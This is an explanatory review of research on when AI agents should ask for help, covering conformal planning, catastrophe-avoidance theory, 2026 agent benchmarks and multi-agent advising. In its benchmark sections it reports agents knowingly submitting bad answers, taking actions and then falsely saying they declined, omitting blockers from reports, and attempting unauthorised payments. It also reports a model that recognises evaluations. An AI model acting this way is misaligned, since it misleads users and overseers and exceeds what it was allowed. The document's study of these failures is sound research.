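But KnowNo's guarantee is an average over all situations. A robot could meet an 85% target by succeeding in 95% of common tasks and 45% of rare ones, if the rare ones made up a fifth of the total. The guarantee also treats a person stopping the robot and the robot putting a metal bowl in the microwave as equal failures, although the second is much more harmful. And KnowNo doesn't account for the burden of asking a person a question, so it will ask even when both remaining options are harmless.

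For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each example by the step where the model gave the right option its lowest probability, so that the guarantee covers the whole task. They tested this method on a robot arm that sorted toy food by a person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. KnowNo completed 74% of the 50 trials, compared with 38% for a robot that never asked for help. However, it asked for help in 92% of the trials and at 58% of the steps, so it was not very independent.

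The guarantee holds only if new situations come from the same source as the examples, the text given to the model describes the scene correctly, and the robot can carry out its plan. In the kitchen, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. The person also has to answer correctly. If a robot with an 85% target asks for help in 67% of cases and the person chooses wrongly in a tenth of those, the guaranteed rate falls to about 78%.

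Later researchers have tried to relax these assumptions or to reduce the number of questions. *Introspective Planning* (2024) gives one example in which KnowNo asks needlessly and another in which it goes too far. Its method has the model explain the task before the conformal step, and this produced more precise sets of options.

In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) trained the model to produce smaller sets of options. Their training penalises the model for rating a wrong option highly only when the right option is already in the set, so the model first learns to include the right option and then to rule out wrong ones. On tasks in a small grid world with a 95% target, the model asked for help at 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the model, Gemma3-1B, had asked at every step, so ordinary fine-tuning accounted for most of the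 reduction. The trained model also met the target on 80 tasks with unfamiliar objects and layouts, although the guarantee doesn't cover such changes.

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, drop the assumption that new situations resemble old ones. Their robot predicts a range for the action an expert would take, and asks for help when the range gets too wide. With a target of 90%, the range widens by 0.9 units when the expert's action falls outside it and narrows by 0.1 when it falls inside, so the changes balance out when nine in ten actions fall inside. If the expert gives feedback only a tenth of the time, each adjustment is ten times larger to make up for the missing feedback. When an expert who had wiped a surface in straight lines switched to a zigzag, the robot detected the mismatch and asked for help more often. The 90% target is guaranteed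 only in the long run, and a real robot may make many errors before reaching it.

### Errors that cannot be undone

Success targets and averages are unsuitable when a single error can cause an irreversible catastrophe, because a target accepts some failures and an average lets later successes make up for an early error. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore define the payoff of each step as the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has a high average payoff, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps is only about 37%.

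They compare the agent with a mentor, who shows what they would do whenever the agent asks. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own:

regret = μ₁(mentor) × … × μ_T(mentor) − μ₁(agent) × … × μ_T(agent)

Here μ is the payoff at a step and T is the number of steps. The agent should bring its regret close to zero while asking about a shrinking share of the steps.

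Most learning algorithms try every action and keep those that work. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) use a problem they call "Heaven or Hell" to show why this fails. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell which is which without trying one, and if it picks the wrong one, it cannot go back.

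The 2024 paper proves that if an agent asks its mentor about only a vanishing share of the steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1. This means that in the worst case the agent will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so the agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer in one.

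Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It has no answer for at least 9,000 sections, so it guesses in about 900,000 steps and is wrong in half of them. In the proof's construction, each wrong guess may carry an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but over 450,000 wrong guesses the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about 1 in 77,000.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's behaviour follows a simple enough pattern. The algorithm in the 2024 paper keeps a weighted list of policies that the mentor might be following, and asks the mentor for help at random moments to update the weights. At each step, it picks a policy from the list and looks up the action that policy would take. Before acting, it checks whether the mentor has ever chosen that action in a similar situation, and asks for help if the mentor hasn't.

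Updating the weights keeps the number of mistakes low, and the similarity check keeps each mistake cheap. The second part works because of an assumption called local generalization:

|μ(x, mentor's action in x) − μ(x, mentor's action in x′)| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

An action that the mentor chose in situation x′ is therefore almost as safe in a similar situation x as the action the mentor would choose there, even if the two actions differ. The number L limits how quickly the risk can grow as the situations become less alike.

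With two possible actions, Plaut and colleagues prove that

expected regret = O((dL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T)

expected questions = O(T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × ((d/σ) log T + Dⁿ))

The notation O(…) means "at most a constant times this, for large T". Here d measures how complex the mentor's possible policies are, σ measures how evenly situations are spread, n is the number of values needed to describe a situation, and D is how far apart situations can be. As T grows, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps at which it asks for help both approach zero. Another result in the paper covers more than two actions.

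The 2025 paper extends this to agents that must also earn reward, because an agent could avoid most catastrophes by doing nothing useful. It proves that the average gap in reward between mentor and agent approaches zero, even though the environment never resets and the agent may never see the same situation twice.

These results concern very long runs. When ten numbers describe each situation, making the run a million times longer only about halves the 2025 paper's upper limit on the share of steps at which the agent asks for help. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

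It also needs to know which policies the mentor might be following, much as a KWIK learner needs the true hypothesis on its list. And it needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, which no one has. For example, 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped between those sizes, a measure based on size alone would still treat the spots as alike, and the agent would not ask for help when it should.

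### Mentors who are wrong, slow or tired

The theorems compare the agent with its mentor, so they show that the agent is safe only to the extent that the mentor is. If the mentor is 99.9% safe at each step, an agent with no regret has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely. The 2025 paper describes a result by Kosoy (2019) in which the agent can do better than its mentor and eventually reach the best possible reward. This result requires that the mentor take only safe actions and have some chance of choosing the best one, and that the number of possible environments be finite.

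An agent that doesn't know how good its helper is can learn from the helper's record, but this takes time. If it has checked 20 of a helper's answers and found 18 right, the helper's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. In the opening example, a helper whose answers the agent simply follows has to be right more than 80% of the time to be worth asking, so the agent can't tell from this record whether to ask. Accuracy also depends on the question. The person who wants the pit-stop count knows what they mean by "quick", but may not know which table records the stops.

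The way an agent asks for help can make a right answer more likely. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which people received sets of possible answers from a model. People were more accurate when the sets grew with the model's uncertainty than when all sets were the same size, although both kinds were equally likely to contain the right answer. A robot that asks "the plastic bowl or the metal one?" when it is unsure only between those two may therefore get better help than one that always lists the same number of options.

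Sometimes an agent has to decide when to hand control to a helper it has never worked with. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 methods for this in 19 simulated environments, with a fixed penalty for each step the expert controlled. The agent could not practise with the expert, so the researchers chose between strategies by having the trained agent play the expert and a deliberately weakened copy play the agent. No method was consistently the best, and all performed much worse than a near-optimal strategy that had been allowed to train with the real expert on the real tasks.

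Asking is worth less when the helper is slow or may not reply. If waiting for the 90%-accurate helper takes away another 0.3 points, asking is worth 0.1 instead of 0.4, and the agent should act alone once its confidence passes 77.5%. If the helper replies only half the time and the agent abstains when it gets no reply, asking is again worth 0.1.

If no helper is available, the agent can still abstain in unfamiliar situations. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that can follow an existing policy or do nothing, when an error can cause an arbitrarily large loss. They prove that an agent that always acts on its first step, however strange the situation, can have an infinite expected loss. Their cautious algorithm acts only in situations close enough to familiar ones, and gradually learns where acting is worthwhile. But the agent learns nothing when it abstains.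 If every situation is very unfamiliar, it cannot learn safely, so Liaw and Plaut conclude that it should always abstain. A mentor's answer would let it learn without the risk of acting.

Helpers may also get tired of being asked. The theorems limit the number of questions, but they assume that the mentor answers the last one as well as the first. Suppose the first question carries a penalty of 0.2, and each later one carries a penalty 0.1 larger than the one before. With the 90% helper, the first question is worth 0.4 and the fifth is worth nothing. Asking the first question also raises the penalty for every later one, so its total penalty is more than 0.2, and the agent should save its questions for the cases where they help most. Fatigue can also make the helper less accurate. If their accuracy drops from 90% to 80%, asking loses as much value as if the penalty for a question had tripled.

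## Whether language-model agents ask when they should

In the previous section's calculations, the agent knows its chance of being right. An agent working on a real request first has to notice that something is missing. Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether language-model agents notice such gaps and what they do next.

### HiL-Bench

The pit-stop request comes from HiL-Bench, which Trinh and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published in April 2026. It has 300 tasks. In half of them the agent writes a database query in the language SQL, and in the other half it changes the code of a large software project. Annotators took tasks with complete instructions from existing benchmarks and created three to five gaps in each. The gaps are of three kinds:

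- Missing information (42%): a required value appears nowhere, like the cut-off for a quick pit stop.
- Ambiguous requests (36%): the wording allows several readings. "The early days of the platform", for example, could mean almost any period.
- Contradictory information (22%): two parts of the request conflict. One task asks for statistics about schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

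Agents discover most gaps only after they have started work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 11% of the gaps in the SQL tasks when it had only the task description, compared with 61% when it could also look at the database.

The agent can send questions to a simulated human, played by the language model Llama 3.3 70B. If a question targets one of the gaps, the agent receives the missing fact. Otherwise it receives only the words "irrelevant question". An overly broad question counts as irrelevant, and a question about two gaps resolves at most one.

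Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure they call Ask-F1:

precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions asked

recall = gaps resolved ÷ all gaps in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five gaps has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 14.5%, while an ordinary average would be 44%.

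The table shows how four models did. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts passes.

| Tasks | Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it has to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| SQL | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| SQL | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
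| SQL | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Every model was capable of solving most of the tasks and had a way to get the facts it lacked, yet the best of them solved fewer than half of the SQL tasks and fewer than a tenth of the software tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that software tasks are harder in this respect because models have learned so much about ordinary engineering practice that they fill in missing details with the usual choice, without detecting that anything was missing.

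The drop in solved tasks is larger than the failure to ask that causes it, because missing one gap is enough to fail a task. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61.2% of the gaps in the SQL tasks. If each task had four gaps and the model found them independently, it would find all four in 14% of attempts and have a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. That is close to the 39.3% of tasks it actually solved. Recall, the share of gaps resolved, is therefore a better guide than the pass rate to how often a model misses a gap.

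Later models show some progress. GPT-5.5 solved 32% of the software tasks, far more than any earlier model, and resolved 55% of the gaps in them. It solved 27% of the SQL tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 15% of the software tasks, up from 9% for Opus 4.6, but stayed at 39% on SQL.

### Different ways of failing to ask

GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 averaged between 1.0 and 1.8 questions per task, although the average task had almost four gaps. Most of their failures came from a wrong belief that they applied consistently. In a task about mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. In another, it wrote in its notes that the database had no "economic_resilience" column but used that column anyway.

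Gemini 3.1 Pro asked a simulated human 6.6 questions per SQL task, but only about a third of them targeted missing information. Having someone to ask still seems to have helped it act. Without the simulated human, it often explored the database but never ran the decisive query. With the simulated human, such failures fell from 28 to 3. Its tool-use failures fell from 50 to 17 overall. Those caused by wrong inputs, such as a wrong column name, fell only from 19 to 14, so their share rose from 38% to 82%, an increase that Trinh and colleagues stress.

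Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.5 questions per SQL task and resolved more gaps than the other models, but it had trouble finishing tasks. It used two to five times as much text as any other model, and in 33 of its 40 tool-use failures without the simulated human, it never made the decisive tool call.

When the models could ask for help, all four knowingly submitted bad answers, the behavior described in the first section. This accounted for 8 of Claude's 20 alignment failures on SQL tasks, 12 of 34 for GPT-5.3-Codex, 11 of 35 for Gemini and 6 of 21 for GPT-5.4. Trinh and colleagues treat the behavior as typical of Claude, which had the highest share of such cases when it had nobody to ask. Claude differed from the other models mainly in writing down that the task was impossible before it submitted.

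These counts are approximate because a language model sorted the failures into types and people checked only samples of its work. The published agreement score of 0.93 measures how consistent the model was with itself across repeated runs.

Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, describe such behaviour as monitoring without control, in Nelson and Narens's terms, and argue that the usual design of agents does not provide for control. An agent typically has components for planning, memory, tools and the order of its steps, but none that monitors the whole run and can interrupt it. They propose adding one and testing it by giving agents unsolvable tasks and checking whether the agents notice the problem without being told to look for one.

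### Training a model to ask

Most training rewards a model for finishing tasks, so a question earns nothing in itself. Trinh and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3 32B by reinforcement learning with rewards for the questions instead:

- 0.3 points for each question that targets an unresolved gap;
- minus 0.1 points for each question that is irrelevant or repeats a resolved one;
- at the end, the share of the gaps that the model found, so that finding three of four earns another 0.75.

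Training did not reward Ask-F1 directly because the model would get only one score at the end of a long run, with no indication of which questions helped.

These rewards can favor asking even when a question will probably find nothing. In a task with four gaps, a question that finds one earns 0.3 points at once and 0.25 at the end, while a useless question loses 0.1. If p is the chance that the question finds a gap, asking raises the expected reward when 0.55p − 0.1(1 − p) is above zero, which happens when p is above about 15%. A busy person might want a stricter rule, and increasing the penalty for a useless question to 0.55 would raise the threshold to 50%.

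The model trained on 120 tasks of each type, in separate runs. On 30 new tasks of the same type, its precision and recall rose, and it solved more of the tasks. Training on SQL tasks also improved its questions in software tasks, and training on software tasks improved its questions in SQL tasks, though by less. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty it cannot resolve alone.

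The transfer is evidence against the simple explanation that the model memorised which database terms tend to be vague. But both types of task came from the same benchmark, with the same simulated human and at least three gaps in every task, so a model could improve on both by learning to expect gaps. To rule this out, the researchers would also have to test the model on tasks with no gaps and count its needless questions.

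### Knowing when to stop

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs each complete task, which the agent should carry out, with a version containing a single change that makes going ahead wrong. In the changed version, the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. The change may remove a detail from the request, take away a tool or put conflicting evidence in the files. The benchmark's 263 pairs are set in 42 simulated workplaces and services where agents can send emails, delete files or make payments.

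Each pair has one task where the agent should act and one where it should stop, and the agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero. An agent that acts at random with probability p gets both right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. Gemini acted correctly in about 90% of the tasks it should have carried out and stopped in 65% of those it should not have carried out. Claude's figures were 77% and 79%, and it was the only model that was better at stopping than at acting. On average, the models acted correctly 81% of the time and stopped correctly 59% of the time.

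Skill at a task did not help a model stop when it should. Within each model, success on one half of a pair was almost unrelated to success on the other. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping than their predecessors, but newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting and worse at stopping.

Scores varied widely with the type of problem, averaging 67% where the agent lacked a necessary tool and 28% where its sources contradicted each other. An agent can't proceed without the tool, but it can get past a contradiction by believing one of the sources. Of the failures in which the problem came to light during the task, 74% occurred after a tool had returned the information that should have stopped the agent. In one case, GPT-5.4 repeated the label "Confidential – Embargoed" and then produced the protected content.

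#### Refusing too late

An agent can also refuse only after it has acted. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook on contradictory terms, seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, which would have left a real traveller without a ticket. In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those where the agent should have stopped, it took the action and then told the user that it had declined. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did this in roughly a tenth of the tasks that involved changing something. A false report like this is worse than no report, because it leaves the user with no reason to check what happened.

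In another 18% of the runs, the agent took no harmful action but never said it had stopped. Liu and colleagues count these runs as failures, which is strict if the aim is to prevent damage but reasonable if someone is waiting for the result.

The agents were no more careful when a mistake would have done more than give the user a wrong answer. They refused or asked in 63% of responses on tasks that involved actions such as payments and deletions, and in 62% on tasks that involved only providing information. Three models tried to transfer $5 million that they should not have sent, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

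The value-of-asking calculation suggests that agents could improve simply by delaying each irreversible step until they have made every check that might reveal a reason not to take it. For example, checking whether a seat is available takes the same effort before or after cancelling a booking, but is far more useful before.

A related question is how long an agent should keep trying at a task that has become impossible. Liu and colleagues describe parallel work by Luo and colleagues, who altered web-shopping and command-line tasks so that some could not be completed, for instance because the item to be found was missing. Luo and colleagues measured whether and how quickly agents gave up.

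### Asking about the facts that matter

In HiL-Bench, every gap matters by design. Real requests leave out many facts, most of which don't affect what the agent should do. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can tell which missing facts matter. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles, assigning nurses and scheduling flights. The agent has a request and some out-of-date records. An "operator", usually simulated, knows what has changed that day but answers only questions about specific objects.

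In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. The records show that vehicle 1 must return by 11:40, but today it has to be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 also has to return earlier than usual, by 10:40, but the best plan has it back by then anyway. Tang and colleagues call the second fact a twin of the first, meaning that it has the same form and sounds just as important but doesn't change the best plan.

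A solver, a program that finds the best plan exactly, works out how much each fact matters. It first gives every plan a loss, which is 0 for the best possible plan, 1 for a plan that cannot be carried out, and otherwise the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best. Then

value of a fact = the smallest, over all plans, of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true)

A fact is worth the loss that remains when an agent does not know it and picks the safest plan. Suppose a driver's usual route is impossible if the driver has to be back by 10:00, and a shorter route works either way but is 10% worse than the best plan if the driver can stay out. The shorter route is the safest choice, so knowing whether the driver has to be back by 10:00 is worth 0.1.

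A fact can affect the outcome without being worth asking about, because it may not change what the agent should do. In a task about blending sweets, today's price of glucose syrup lowers the highest possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the same blend remains the best. The price of maltose changes the best blend, so it is the only one of the two worth asking about. The value of asking also depends on what the agent already knows. A 25-minute limit on rides makes no difference if the agent's records are otherwise right, but it changes the best plan once the agent knows about the day's other changes.

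The table shows the results for four models with a simulated operator. The losses are for the first plan that each model submitted.

| Model | Questions per task | Loss, has to ask | Loss, told everything | Facts that matter: learned | Twins: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
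| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

GPT-6.1 Sol planned almost perfectly when it had all the facts, but when it had to ask for them, 58% of its first plans could not be carried out. It learned only slightly more of the facts that mattered than of their twins, and because each task was run only once, the difference could be partly chance. This difference disappeared on the 17 large tasks for which the solver could prove the best plan. On those tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the twins.

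Asking more questions would not solve this problem. The agents could run a solver themselves, so before asking when a vehicle will return, an agent could check whether an earlier return would change its plan. Tang and colleagues propose agents that make such checks as a next step.

Feedback hid much of the difference between agents that asked well and agents that asked badly. The agents could revise a rejected plan twice. After those revisions, the first three models in the table all had a loss between 0.42 and 0.45, and the loss of GLM-5.3 Flash, which hardly asked anything, fell from 0.98 to 0.62. A test that scored only the final plan would therefore credit an agent for improvements that came from feedback. This may be acceptable where a rejected plan does no harm, but a delivery firm would want to know that a road is closed before sending a lorry down it.

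### Predicting success at a task

Agents may ask too rarely partly because they expect to succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at giving higher estimates to tasks they could solve than to tasks they could not.

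In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine such tasks in a row as paid contracts. Success earned $1, failure lost $1, and the model had a 50% chance of solving each task. A model that accepted every contract or declined every contract would break even on average. One that accepted only the tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

The models' decisions largely made sense given their estimates, but the estimates were too high. GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost every contract and made almost no profit. After seeing its earlier failures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet soon accepted only about half of the contracts, which increased its profit. Greater caution was enough for it to make use of its ability to recognise which tasks it would fail, even though that ability had not improved.

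Experience within a single long task helped less. Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 software problems and asked for a new estimate after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 harder software problems and put the question to a second agent built on the same model. This reviewer could read the code but not run it. It gave an estimate before the work started, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished solution. In one version, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving the final estimate.

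| Model | Actual success | Estimate after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Seeing the finished solution did not help the reviewers separate successes from failures, and may have made them slightly worse at it, although 100 tasks are too few to be sure. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a tidy solution reassures the reviewer. Before one task, GPT's reviewer gave a 45% chance of success because the agent would need the exact name of a browser setting and had nowhere to look it up. After seeing a plausible solution, which in fact failed, it raised the estimate to 82%.

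Estimates usually fell over the course of a run, in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but they fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. Barkan and colleagues found instead that Claude Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked. The results may differ because those models were judging their own work, while here a second agent was judging work it observed.

Looking for bugs lowered the estimates, which made them more realistic. For GPT, they fell by almost the same amount on successes and failures, so a developer could get the same benefit by subtracting a constant from every estimate. For Claude, they fell by 16 points on failures and 8 on successes, which would be a real improvement in judgement if the difference held up in a larger sample.

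These estimates would be a poor basis for deciding when to ask. Across all the models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher. An agent that asked for help only when its estimate was below 70% would have gone ahead with most of the tasks it failed.

### Obstacles that agents leave out

When an agent cannot finish part of a task and has nobody to ask, it can still tell the user what went wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. They scored about the same as that model on most other tests of this kind, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

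OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on a test named "Blocker Deception". A model could omit an obstacle because it intends to mislead, as the name implies, or because it has learned to write reports that sound complete. Either way, if an agent could not open one of the twelve files it was asked to summarise and its summary does not mention this, the user will assume the summary covers all twelve.

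Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. This suggests that the models had detected many of the obstacles and only needed to be told to report them. Such omissions are much easier to fix than gaps the models don't notice, because an instruction to report any obstacle wouldn't help with those. But the instructions are part of Codex, so developers who use the models in other software may have to write their own.

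### Simulated helpers and planted gaps

All these benchmarks use artificial conditions, which might exaggerate how badly agents ask. HiL-Bench is deliberately hard. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if models without access to the simulated human solved it at most 5% of the time. They also rejected any gap that an experienced developer could fill with a common default, such as retrying a failed connection three times. Ordinary work has many such gaps, and guessing is often the right choice. The fall from 90.7% to 39.3% therefore shows what happens when guessing rarely works, not how often agents fail in ordinary use.

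The simulated human is also less helpful than a colleague, who would answer both parts of a question like "What counts as quick, and which races do you want?" In validation, it failed to recognise about 9% of the questions that human annotators had judged relevant. If that rate applied to each question independently, an agent that asked four relevant questions would get all four answers at the first attempt 69% of the time.

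In other ways, simulated helpers are unrealistically good. The simulated user that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built has a precisely defined intent and answers every question immediately. If its background information does not cover a question, it replies that the question is irrelevant. A real person may be unsure what they want, or answer a slightly different question.

Tang and colleagues measured some of these differences by having 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. People wrote shorter replies than an ordinary simulated operator. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of simulated replies. Often they only said that the plan was wrong. An agent that relies on corrections will therefore have more difficulty working with real people, and has more reason to ask good questions at the start.

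The same sessions show how much the simulation exaggerated the original failure. The table gives the share of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's plans for the same 22 tasks that could not be carried out.

| Operator | First plan, agent has to ask | First plan, told everything | Final plan, agent has to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.9% | 6.3% | 7.6% |
| Ordinary simulated operator | 48.5% | 3.0% | 6.1% |

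Missing information raised the failure rate by about 27 percentage points with human helpers and about 45 with the simulated operator. By this measure, the simulation overstated the problem by more than half, but most of the problem remained with human helpers.

Tang and colleagues then built a more realistic simulated operator from the records of these sessions and used it for their main results. It withheld the correcting fact in 48% of cases, close to the human figure, and led to final plans about as good as those made with people. But the benchmark's main score is for first plans, and with this operator 16 of DeepSeek's 24 first plans could not be carried out, twice the rate with people. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different solvers and slightly different tasks, but the first-plan scores may well understate how well GPT-6.1 Sol and the other models would do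 with people.

The people in the study were not experts. They had a list of the facts, and software could point out which fact a question was about. A real dispatcher has to remember that a driver is leaving early, and may not think of it until a plan makes it obvious.

Some of the findings do not depend much on how the helper behaves. GPT-5.3-Codex asked roughly one question per SQL task, however good the answers might have been. GPT-6.1 Sol chose which objects to ask about, and in the 17 large tasks its questions targeted 24% of the facts that mattered and 21% of the twins. In AgentAbstain nobody answers questions, and agents still went ahead after reading the evidence that should have stopped them.

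Data from ordinary use would give a fuller answer. The coding agent Claude Code has a tool for asking the user questions, and Codex and Cursor have interactive modes, but none of these benchmarks measures how often agents use them at work. Trinh and colleagues link silent guessing to a failure rate of more than 90% in company trials of agents, but they don't measure how many of those failures a question would have prevented. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of how clarifying questions affect people who use language models, reports that users complain most often about violated constraints, such as a hotel over budget. In some of those cases, the user had presumably stated the constraint and the model ignored it, so a question would not have helped.

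The tests could also make agents look better than they are. According to its system card, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing that it was being evaluated. A model that recognises that a fact has been left out as a test may ask for it, but guess when a real user leaves out the same fact.

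## Asking and advising among several agents

In most of the tests in the previous section, the helper had the missing fact and lost nothing by sharing it. This changes when the helper is another agent with its own task to learn. If the pit-stop agent asks a second agent that works with the same racing database, the second agent may not know the cut-off either, and answering takes time away from its own work. If the two compete for the same jobs, the second agent may gain by giving a wrong figure.

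### Action advising

Researchers have studied the first two problems mostly with reinforcement learning agents that learn a task side by side. In action advising, one agent tells another which action it would take in the other's situation, and the other usually takes it. Early versions assumed that the adviser was an expert whose behaviour no longer changed. In 2017, da Silva, Glatt and Costa, in *Simultaneously Learning and Advising in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, dropped that assumption. In their method, AdHocTD, every agent starts as a learner and can both ask and advise:

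1. An agent checks how often it has been in its current situation. The less often it has been there, the more likely it is to ask for advice.
2. The request goes to every agent within reach. Each one decides whether to answer, based on its own experience of that situation.
3. An agent that answers names the action it would take itself.
4. The asker takes the action that most advisers named. If nobody answers, it acts on its own.

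The two probabilities are

P(ask) = (1 + v)^(−√n)

P(give) = 1 − (1 + w)^(−d√n)

Here n is the number of times the agent making the decision has visited the situation, and v and w are constants. The adviser also uses d, the difference between the long-run rewards it expects from its best and worst actions, which measures how much the choice matters. The table uses the experiments' values, v = 0.5 and w = 1.5.

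| Earlier visits | Chance of asking | Chance of answering, d = 0.5 | Chance of answering, d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 25 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

Each agent also has two budgets, one for receiving advice and one for giving it, because communication and attention are limited. An unanswered request doesn't reduce the budget for receiving advice.

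The majority vote protects the asker from a single bad adviser, but only if the advisers make different mistakes. With two possible actions and three advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 70% of the time if they all learned the same mistakes. With just two advisers, as in the experiments, there is no majority when they disagree.

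Da Silva and colleagues tested the method in simulated robot football, where three learning agents tried to score against a goalkeeper that used the program of a former champion team. Each agent could receive and give advice up to 1,000 times each. Over 50 runs, agents using AdHocTD scored significantly more often than agents without advice from about the 1,400th practice attempt until training ended at the 5,000th. The AdHocTD agents used less than 40% of their advice allowances.

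An older method, in which advisers considered only how much the choice mattered, made learning worse at first and did not help later. Early in training, an agent's reward estimates are unreliable, so a large difference between them may not show that the choice matters. AdHocTD reduces this problem by also counting visits to each state. In a variant, the asker stated its intended action so that advisers could stay silent when they agreed, which gave the same performance with less advice.

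Agents can also learn when to advise instead of following a fixed formula. *Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trains them to do so and, in one experiment, applies a penalty for each piece of advice exchanged. The penalty accounts for the helper's effort, which AdHocTD only limits.

### Why familiarity is a poor guide

AdHocTD judges how much an agent knows about a situation by how often the agent has visited it. An agent that has made the same mistake on each of 100 visits will therefore rarely ask for advice and will readily give it. Da Silva and colleagues themselves call the number of visits a very coarse estimate of how good an agent's behaviour is.

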